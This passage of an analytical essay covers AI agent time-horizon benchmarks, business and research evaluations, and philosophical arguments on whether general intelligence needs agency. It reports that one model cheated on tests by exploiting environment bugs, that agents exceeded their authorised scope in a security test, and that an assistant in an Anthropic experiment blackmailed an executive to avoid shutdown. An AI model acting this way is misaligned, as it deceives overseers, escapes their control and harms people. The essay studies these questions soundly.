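The 80 per cent horizon is the task length t at which P is 0.8, which makes (t ÷ h)^b equal to 1/4. If b is 1, t is a quarter of h, so an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would manage 80 per cent only on tasks of up to 4 hours, and 99 per cent only on tasks of less than 10 minutes. The gap is this large because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so tasks must be much shorter before the agent becomes much more reliable. These figures are close to those reported for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR put its 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more, and the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours for its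 80 per cent horizon.

METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could change the result.

One of the method's lead authors explains in a METR note (2026) that a 16-hour horizon measures how much human labour an agent can replace, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work alone for 16 hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

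### The newest values, and the 16-hour limit

METR can estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time only if the agent fails a fair number of the longer tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in its early 2026 suite were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When an agent solves some of the longest tasks, its 50 per cent point could be almost anywhere beyond them, and one more success or failure can change the estimate a lot. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because when METR (2026) introduced this suite, it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the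 rest.

Cheating also makes an agent's time horizon hard to measure. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Sol's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those attempts, and METR considered none of the estimates reliable.

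METR's 20 November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks about a work week long, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

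| Model | 50% time horizon | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | Included only for comparison |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | Confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | At least 16 hours | At the limit of the older tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 to more than 270 hours | Depends on how METR counts cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) | About a work week | Press figure, without an interval |

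The last value should be more trustworthy than a similar one from the older suite, because the new suite has longer tasks that an agent can fail. Because the suites differ, the last two rows aren't strictly comparable.

The time a task takes a human is a reasonable guide to how hard it is for an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's public data, finds that task length predicts difficulty well overall, but that the relationship has a noticeable kink for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. This kink affects the early part of the time-horizon trend more than the latest values.

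A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace office workers. He objects that METR used times from a small, unrepresentative group of people, and he quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program can score every task. No task involves dealing with another agent, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Witkin goes too far, since a rise from minutes to days must reflect some real improvement in software work. But the list he quotes is a good description of what running a business adds.

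### Shops, freelance projects and office software

The best-known business test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gives an agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a small daily fee. Each step is easy, but a run covers months of simulated time, so the test mostly measures whether the agent stays coherent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the human baseline, which is very weak because only one person was tested. Every model also had runs that went badly wrong. Agents forgot orders, or misread a delivery schedule and never recovered.

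Those models are long out of date. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a second version of the test, which simulates a whole year, with about $8,000. Andon Labs, the company that makes the test, estimated that good play would earn roughly $63,000.

*AutoVend* (2026) makes the job harder by giving one agent 20 vending machines in places such as factories, campuses and apartment buildings. The machines share a warehouse, but its stock can't be sold until someone makes a paid trip to load it into a machine. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple program that reordered stock by fixed rules.

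In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. Anthropic said it wouldn't have hired Claude for the job, although nobody ran a similar shop for comparison. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money.

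Freelance work provides a clearer human standard. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and games. Half had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Reviewers compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7 per cent.

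These scores are from October 2025 and are a poor guide to today's agents, but they can be compared with METR's figure for the same model. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If b is 1, METR's curve predicts that it should complete an 11.5-hour task about 17 per cent of the time, ten times its actual success rate on freelance projects. So the projects were much harder for agents than their length suggests, perhaps because many required seeing what a design looked like, and because a client can reject work for reasons no automatic test would catch.

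OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can use ordinary computer programs, typically by looking at the screen and moving the mouse as a person would. OpenAI reported in September that Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. People scored about 72 per cent on the original OSWorld in 2024, but the second version has different tasks, so Astra's similar score doesn't mean it has reached human level. A failure rate above a quarter would also be a serious problem in a job that involves ten such tasks a day.

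### AI research inside the companies

The companies that build agents also use them for research, and have begun to publish how well the agents perform. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The same month, OpenAI said that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

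OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update published in November, counts only the tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied a lot by type of work:

| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
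| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

The second and fourth rows come from a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The summary also mentions OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The agents have improved more than the figures suggest if staff now delegate harder work, but less than the figures suggest if staff have learned to avoid hopeless requests.

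Naam used these figures to argue that METR's graph is badly misleading. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for unclear requests and broken tools. At Google, the figure is about 9 minutes. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because the two kinds of horizon are based on different people's working time. METR's testers are skilled but new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, a ten-hour task for METR is a one-hour task for an OpenAI researcher, and the unexplained gap shrinks to a factor of three or four. That is still substantial, but it doesn't justify calling the benchmark wrong.

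Four outside researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that AI was speeding up research there, but mostly as an assistant. They reported on 5 November that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, found that people remained in control, and saw "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Staff with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but if they were right, most of that extra productivity didn't lead to faster progress.

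Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had METR remove the most important evidence from the public version. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusion. METR's shorter evaluations also depend on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), and OpenAI had to approve the summary about Sol.

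### Slips or missing skills

The simplest explanation for why agents fail long tasks is that small errors accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of completing 100 independent steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent reliability, the chance is about 90 per cent. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, without learning anything new.

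The philosopher Toby Ord showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that this idea fits METR's early data quite well. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, it has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of about 5 hours, close to the 4 hours from METR's curve. METR's researchers also suspected that errors were accumulating. They wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for single steps. They attributed the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes.

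An agent's ability to recover from mistakes matters as much as its accuracy. If an agent with 99 per cent reliability at each step repaired half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37 to 61 per cent. Researchers can therefore test whether accumulating errors explain an agent's failures by checking and correcting its work after each step. The agent should succeed much more often if occasional slips are the problem, but it will fail at the same step again if it lacks a necessary skill.

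An even simpler test is to run the same task several times. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips can't easily explain this, because a task with an even chance of success would succeed in all six runs only 1.6 per cent of the time, and fail in all six just as rarely.

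So for at least that model, success depended much more on the task than on luck. GPT-5 may have lacked a skill that some tasks required, or some tasks may have contained far more difficult steps than others of the same length. A half-life can still describe the average over many tasks, even if hardly any single task follows it. The 37 per cent calculation is best understood as a warning about long jobs made of easy, similar steps, such as restocking a vending machine for a year.

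### Memory and learning on the job

GPT-5 also scored zero for long-term memory storage on the psychometric test of general intelligence, and poor memory is an obvious possible cause when an agent forgets an order. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the text of a job exceeds this limit, the harness has to drop or summarise older material.

In their simulation, Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between when an agent's context window filled up and when the agent went wrong, so running out of room was probably not the main cause of the failures. Experiments on goal drift similarly suggested that models were copying their own earlier behaviour more than losing track of distant instructions.

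But memory was a bottleneck for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where it did far better with a harness that kept a fuller record of the game. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because both runs used the same model, although they also differed in other settings. The two results are compatible because a vending machine agent can look up its stock and bank balance at any time, whereas a player who loses the record of earlier moves can't find out what those moves did.

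An agent can keep a record of a mistake without learning from it. During Project Vend, staff pointed out to Claude that an employee discount made little sense when nearly all its customers were employees. Claude agreed and announced that the discounts would end, but within days it was offering them again. A person who did this would probably still remember the conversation but have failed to make a habit of acting on it, which a model with fixed parameters can't do by itself.

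The difference in speed between METR's testers and experienced staff roughly shows how much learning on the job helps. If someone who knows a project can work up to ten times faster than an equally skilled newcomer, an agent that starts every task as a newcomer is at a large disadvantage in any job that lasts months. Researchers could measure this disadvantage by giving an agent twenty related tasks in a row, once with its notes from the earlier tasks and once without. If good notes made the later tasks much easier, the agent had mainly lacked memory, but if it read the notes and kept making the same mistakes, it had failed to learn.

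### Perception and judgement

Poor perception is probably a large part of the problem in some jobs, such as those involving architectural drawings or office programs, and irrelevant in others. It explains few of the failures on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work that an agent can do by reading and writing text. The cleanest test is to give an agent the same job in two forms, once through the screen and once through text commands. If it succeeds only with text, it understood the job but couldn't see what it was doing on the screen.

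Weak self-checking affects a wider range of work. METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models each tried to improve on an already excellent entry, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. People had spent roughly $2,500 per percentage point of improvement, most of it on ideas that didn't work.

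METR calculated the budget at which people become cheaper than agents, which it calls the expenditure horizon. For the six models, it ranged from $0 to $3,300. Agents tend to be cheaper for small improvements, but they lose this advantage as the budget grows. Better checking would presumably help them use a large budget well, because a researcher who can tell a real gain from noise knows when to drop an idea and when to keep working on it. The two research agents that abandoned their first ideas after small, weak tests had similar trouble judging when to drop an idea.

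METR's November update contains the best evidence that agents fail partly because of poor judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That task takes few steps, little time and no long-term memory, so accumulated errors and forgetting can't easily explain the result. OpenAI's researchers also said that people were still better at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, and that nearly all the main ideas behind Astra had come from people. One of them doubted that people's advantage would last.

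How models are trained may explain this weakness. Reinforcement learning depends on scoring each attempt, and a choice of research question is much harder to score than a computer program because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

### Is drive what is missing?

If agents failed mainly for lack of drive, they should stop early with time and money left over, and do better when encouraged. Both sometimes happen, so some ability evidently goes unused. The two research agents left more than half their budget unspent, and encouragement improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's block towers.

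The AutoVend results suggest that a lack of motivation isn't the main problem, at least in routine work. A program with no drive outperformed four of the five agents. It applies the same sensible rule every day, which the agents apparently didn't manage to do. This only shows that the job doesn't require motivation, and a more persistent agent might still have done better.

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic added a second agent as a manager, which set targets and urged the shopkeeper on. It also made the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic concluded that the procedures had helped, but that the manager's pressure hadn't helped much. The models and tools changed during the same period, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. Still, the result is what one would expect if the shopkeeper was willing enough and mainly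 needed to check its work.

Agents can also be too persistent. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test continued beyond their authorised scope, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents give up because they lack a goal, whether or not it counts as motivation.

OpenAI later built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. If OpenAI's figures are right, developers can sharply reduce this kind of persistence from one model to the next without making models less capable. Nobody has yet reported a similar improvement in models' ability to judge which research ideas are worth another week of work.

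## Whether general intelligence requires agency

People who say that general intelligence requires agency can mean at least four things. Agency might be part of general intelligence, a cause of it, evidence for it, or only what makes it useful. For the ability to drive, steering is a part, lessons are a cause, a driving test provides evidence, and a car makes the ability useful. Someone who has no car or has forgotten every lesson can still drive, but someone who can't steer can't. Similarly, an oracle, which only answers questions, is ruled out as generally intelligent by definition only if agency is part of general intelligence.

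### The oracle argument

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego claimed in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about their essay for the university, they sorted the evidence into three ascending tiers: ordinary literacy and conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They think models have reached the first two.

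They concede that models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them. They don't think this matters. In a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces, they compare models with the Oracle of Delphi. Their argument is roughly:

1. General intelligence consists of enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, with human beings as the standard for "enough".
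2. A system that answered questions accurately in many domains would have this breadth and depth, even if it never did anything until someone asked.
3. So a system can be generally intelligent without autonomy.

Johnson also believes that the growing autonomy of AI systems adds nothing to their intelligence, though it makes responsible design more urgent.

Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, found this far too quick. He described a rival argument, which he called plausible without claiming any expertise:

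1. A generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in response to novel situations, and pursue those goals adaptively.
2. Language models lack the agency to do this.
3. So language models aren't generally intelligent.

Conner is right that the oracle can't settle the matter alone, since anyone who accepts his first premise will deny that the oracle is generally intelligent. But he gives no argument for that premise. "Form new goals" is also ambiguous, since the goals could be subgoals or final goals. A system that could never form a subgoal would be too rigid to count as generally intelligent, but language model agents form them all the time, so his second premise is false in this sense. If he means final goals, the second premise is probably true of current models, at least when nobody invites them to choose a project, but it's unclear why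 anyone should then accept the first premise. The research assistant in the battery laboratory wouldn't become less intelligent if she spent her whole career on projects her boss assigned.

Chen and colleagues make a similar point about bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner correctly replies that Hawking was an autonomous agent, so his case can't show whether the oracle has general intelligence. People with auto-activation deficit, a rare neurological condition, are a better test. The condition usually follows damage to structures deep in the brain. Patients may sit for hours doing nothing, and some report that their minds are empty. Yet they can often respond normally when given a question or a task, and some have normal scores on intelligence tests. It would be odd to say that these patients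 have general intelligence only while someone is prompting them.

This case only partly supports the oracle argument. The patients became intelligent over decades of acting for themselves, so agency may still have been a cause. They also plan and correct themselves during tasks set by somebody else, which takes some agency. They lack the ability to start tasks on their own, so the case suggests that general intelligence doesn't require much autonomy, but it leaves open whether it requires agency within a task.

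Another commenter, Daniel Story, noted that Chen and colleagues first define AGI informally as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. He used this definition to object to their remarks about bodies, arguing that it makes it fair to ask for abilities particular to humans. The same objection applies to agency, since deciding what to work on next is an important cognitive task. Chen and colleagues could answer that an oracle that answers every question accurately can also answer "Which problem should I work on next?" It can therefore choose a goal, although it never does so unprompted.

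A short program could even turn the oracle into an agent by asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. If the oracle's answers were good enough, the combination would be a capable agent, and nearly all of its intelligence would be in the oracle. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that autonomy is part of general intelligence. However, current models do not answer that well, since staff at both METR and OpenAI have found the models' judgement about research weaker than people's. If models give poor answers when asked what is worth doing, they have a gap in depth by Chen and colleagues' own standard, whether or not they also lack drive.

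### What acting proves

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the same discussion that correct answers can't establish intelligence. In principle, a large enough look-up table could contain a suitable reply to anything a person typed, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin grants this but considers it irrelevant, because his claim is about what intelligence is.

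Agency wouldn't make the table intelligent. Another imaginary table could list a suitable movement for every possible history of observations, and a robot that followed it would be no more intelligent than the first table. So Maudlin's objection counts against defining intelligence by any kind of behaviour, and gives no special reason to require agency.

In practice people have to judge intelligence by behaviour, although Maudlin would also consider how a system came about. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, thinks relying on behaviour is circular for language models, because engineers design them to produce text that seems intelligent and people then treat the text as proof. He tentatively describes intelligence as an inner state that includes an impulse to produce and resolve doubt, which would make something like motivation part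 of it. But he is more willing to judge programming by its results, since code either runs or doesn't. Tasks that involve acting also have many results that can be checked without relying on how plausible an explanation sounds, such as a shopkeeper's bank balance.

Acting successfully is therefore useful evidence of intelligence, but weaker than it might seem. In the AutoVend tests, a program with fixed restocking rules did better than four of the five agents, though nobody thinks it was more intelligent. Success is most informative when the situation is new, because neither the system nor its designers could have prepared the right response. A mathematics problem can be just as new to a model as an unfamiliar game, even though the model only has to write a proof.

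### Learning by acting

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, thinks a system may need agency to become generally intelligent in the first place. Mitchell (2023) makes the argument in an excerpt from his book *Free Agents*:

1. General intelligence requires causal knowledge, because coping with a new situation means knowing why things happen as well as what usually follows what.
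2. Passive observation can't provide this knowledge, because it often doesn't show what would have happened otherwise.
3. So a system that only receives data won't become generally intelligent. It has to act on the world and see how the data change.

Suppose someone records a barometer for 100 days. The needle is low on 30 of them, and there are storms on 27 of those days and on 3 of the other 70. Her records give

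P(storm, if the needle is low) = 27 ÷ 30 = 0.9

This fits two theories. Low air pressure might cause both the reading and the storm, or the needle might cause the storm. To find out which, she could push the needle down by hand on days chosen at random. If air pressure is the cause, storms will be no more common than usual on those days:

P(storm, if she pushes the needle down) = 30 ÷ 100 = 0.3

If the needle causes storms, the figure will stay at 0.9. A few weeks of interfering would probably be enough to tell the two theories apart, while years of watching might not be.

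Mitchell's second premise is slightly too strong, because an accident sometimes has the same effect as a deliberate intervention. If a shop sold a batch of barometers with stuck needles, an observer could learn without touching them that the needles don't cause storms.

More importantly, people can learn from interventions that someone else made. Someone who reads about the fish-oil trial learns what the capsules did without giving anyone a capsule. A model's training text contains a huge number of such reports, along with recipes, repair manuals and stories about what happened when somebody pulled the wrong lever. But these records cover only questions that somebody thought to test and wrote about. A system that encounters a new machine and can't try the buttons must guess what they do or ask a person to press them.

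Reinforcement learning meets the demand more directly, because a model that edits a program and runs it finds out what its edit caused. Mitchell allows that software acting in a simulated environment might be enough, so by his standard today's frontier models may have gained some of their causal knowledge by acting. He was writing in 2023 about systems that often failed in novel situations, and Astra's results on unfamiliar games have made part of that description out of date. He also stated his conclusion cautiously, saying in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 175 Kevin Mitchell* that AGI "may" require making an agent.

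New Savanna's blog reply *Intelligence requires agency* (2023) suggests that even pretraining involves "micro-level agency" in the training program, though not in the finished model. But the program's predictions don't change the training text, so pretraining alone doesn't meet the requirement for agency.

Chai and Railton make a broader version of the argument. Agents act on expectations that the results can contradict, so every action also tests those expectations. They think agency and intelligence evolved together because agents that learned by doing could solve more kinds of problems in more environments. They also cite AlphaZero, whose developers say it played better as they removed human input. Board games are an unusually favourable case, since the rules are complete and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Chai and Railton acknowledge that skills learned in a simulated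 room are hard to transfer to a real one.

At one point they go further and suggest that adjusting to feedback is part of what makes a system solve its own problems, rather than having them solved by chance or by someone else. This is plausible, but the feedback can come from the system's own thinking. Someone who does a long calculation in her head, notices a contradiction and starts again has adjusted to feedback without moving. An oracle could do the same before answering.

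The learning argument therefore gives good reason to think that agency is a cause of general intelligence, but not that it is part of general intelligence. Suppose a company trains a model by letting it act in simulations for months, then copies its parameters to a new computer and uses the copy only to answer questions. The copy has never acted, but it knows everything the original knew. Its knowledge would gradually go out of date, as a retired chemist's does, but a chemist doesn't stop being intelligent when she retires.

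### Goals of one's own

Some philosophers think that AI agents aren't really agents. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent acts by itself according to goals or norms. It draws three conditions from this idea and compares ChatGPT with a bacterium that swims toward sugar.

| Condition | Bacterium | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself and keeps itself distinct from its surroundings | Its metabolism builds its membrane and other parts | People and machines outside it create and maintain it |
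| Normativity: its own survival makes some things good or bad for it | Sugar sustains it and poison destroys it | Developers set its aims from outside, and failure puts it at no risk |
| Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of what it does | It changes direction to reach more sugar | It mostly reacts to prompts, though agent software makes it a partial source |

Cochrane's article in Information Age reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks that minds developed out of the processes by which living bodies rebuild themselves and stay alive. Simple signals for regulating nutrition and warmth came first, then pain and pleasure, and eventually symbolic thought. An AI agent's information-processing has no such connection with the upkeep of its hardware. The combined argument is:

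1. A genuine agent has goals of its own.
2. A system's goals are its own only if they grow out of its activity of keeping itself going.
3. Language models don't keep themselves going.
4. So language models aren't genuine agents.

A conclusion about general intelligence would also require the premise that only genuine agents can be generally intelligent, which neither work defends. Cochrane aims to show that AI agents aren't conscious, while Barandiaran and Almendros try to categorize ChatGPT correctly, calling it a "library-that-talks".

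One reply is that people didn't choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave them hunger and fear, and their parents and teachers gave them many of their other goals. If a goal that comes from outside can never be one's own, then people have none. This is a good answer to the objection that AI agents got their goals from somebody else, but it doesn't address the stronger version of the second premise, which is about what a goal does for the agent now. Eating keeps a person alive, whereas passing a customer's software tests does nothing to keep a model running.

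Many human goals do nothing for survival, though, such as those of a hunger striker. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain such goals because they think people also maintain a mental identity made up of habits and interests. They give the example of a philosopher who struggles to write a good paper about GPT because he identifies as a philosopher. Including mental identity makes their account more plausible, but it also makes the requirements easier for software to meet. An agent that kept notes on its projects, chose new work based on those notes and protected them from deletion would be maintaining something like a set of interests.

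*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* proposes a test of agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. An agent's behaviour must depend on what it has learned and experienced as an individual, as well as on what it can do and where it is. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover fails the test because people decide whether and how it explores. Single-celled organisms apparently fail too, because their reactions depend on their species rather than their individual history, although another account uses bacteria as a standard example of agents. The paper concluded that the language models of 2024 weren't agents, but might become agents if combined with a memory of their own experiences and suitable tools. Many systems built on language models now have some version of both.

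A more basic problem is that sustaining oneself has no obvious connection with general intelligence. Suppose a company made a model earn the money for its own electricity, and let it shut down permanently if it failed. Things could then go well or badly for the model, which on this view would bring it closer to having its own goals. But it wouldn't know more chemistry or plan better than before. Bacteria also sustain themselves, and they can't plan at all.

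Self-preserving behaviour isn't good evidence of such goals either. In *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026), the mathematician David Mumford describes an experiment by Anthropic with an AI office assistant whose goal was to further a company's aims. The assistant learned that the chief executive was going to turn it off, and threatened to reveal his affair, which it had read about in his emails. An assistant that is off can't help the company, so the attempt to stay on could have followed from the goal it was given, even though it looks like an animal defending its life. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect self-preservation to emerge as a subgoal whatever an agent's original goal is (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). An AI agent might therefore try to keep itself running because it already has a goal, whereas on Cochrane's account living things have goals because they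 keep themselves alive.

### Separating intelligence from agency by design

Bengio and colleagues want to build highly capable AI without agency, mainly because they think agents with superhuman abilities could escape human control. They call their proposal Scientist AI. One part of it would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of how uncertain they were. The argument for it, as it bears on intelligence, is:

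1. To understand the world is to find good explanations of the data and use them to estimate what is probably true.
2. Developers can train a system to do this without giving it anything to achieve in the world.
3. Such a system could also help to design experiments.
4. So a system can understand the world and contribute to science without being an agent.

The calculation at its centre averages over theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

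P(answer) = Σ P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, if the theory is true)

For example, suppose there are two theories about why a battery's electrolyte breaks down. Given the data, theory A is 70 per cent likely to be true and theory B 30 per cent. An additive would have a 90 per cent chance of working if A is true and a 20 per cent chance if B is true. The system would then calculate a 69 per cent chance that the additive works, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

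The same numbers can help it choose experiments. Before the additive is tried, the uncertainty about which theory is true is 0.88 bits. If the additive works, theory A becomes 91 per cent likely, and if it fails, theory A drops to 23 per cent. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.53 bits, so the test provides about 0.35 bits of information. An experiment for which both theories predicted the same result would provide none. A system could rank a thousand possible experiments this way without wanting to discover anything, and people could carry out the best ones. This would also answer much of the learning argument, because people would intervene and the system would learn from the results.

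Bengio and colleagues worry that agency could emerge anyway. For instance, a system whose election forecasts influenced voters might make its own predictions come true. They therefore propose training the system on an objective that doesn't depend on its real-world effects, and having it predict what would happen in an imaginary world where it doesn't exist. Their paper is a research plan, so it doesn't show whether such a system would be as capable as the best agents.

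Eric Drexler's model of AI services separates general capability from agency in a different way. The capability comes from a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as developing new services, and no single system has to pursue broad goals. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler still takes it for granted that concerns about agents are important. His model makes it harder to say what is generally intelligent. A hospital can treat almost any illness although no doctor in it can, but somebody still has to send each patient to the right department. In a collection of AI services, a person or another service could assign the tasks, and a service that did this might need a fair amount of agency.

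Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, thinks that such separations are unstable. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who pointed out that a tool and an agent can both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some result. A tool such as Google Maps then displays the answer, while an agent takes the action.

One of Gwern's objections is economic. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only make the decision twice as fast. If the person accounts for a tenth, the limit is ten times as fast. As software improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, and competitors will be tempted to remove her.

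This is a strong argument that agency makes intelligence more useful, and Mumford's comparison of language models to a brain without a frontal lobe also supports this. The frontal lobe, which makes up about 35 per cent of the human cortex, handles movement and planning. People need about twenty years to develop its connections and to learn, partly from mistakes, how to plan and work with others. Mumford thinks AI systems will need similar abilities to take over office jobs. He may be right, but an adviser who can't run an office can still be extremely intelligent.

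Gwern's other objection concerns intelligence itself:

1. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions.
2. So the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and better whenever acting helps.
3. Acting often helps, because a system learns more efficiently if it can choose its data, its experiments and how long to think.
4. So the best agents will probably be more intelligent than the best tools.

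The third premise has good support from statistics. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would. Designs that gather more data where uncertainty is greatest can improve on an even split by 50 per cent or more. The second premise is less secure in practice, because an agent has to learn when not to act, and Gwern acknowledges that it needs enough data to do so.

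Even if the argument succeeds, it only compares agents with tools. The best tool could be less intelligent than the best agent and still be more intelligent than any person. Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's selection of which parts of its input to focus on. Modern language models all do this, so in that sense the oracle is already an agent. General intelligence may well require agency of this kind, but that requirement doesn't exclude the systems that people said lacked agency.

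Other writers doubt that a tool would remain one. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan might recommend using itself as an agent, since it would be one of the most effective resources its owner has. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this. The history of frontier models fits this argument, but the companies that built them wanted agents and trained the models to complete long tasks. This history is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a system that developers trained only to explain data.

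### Agency without intelligence

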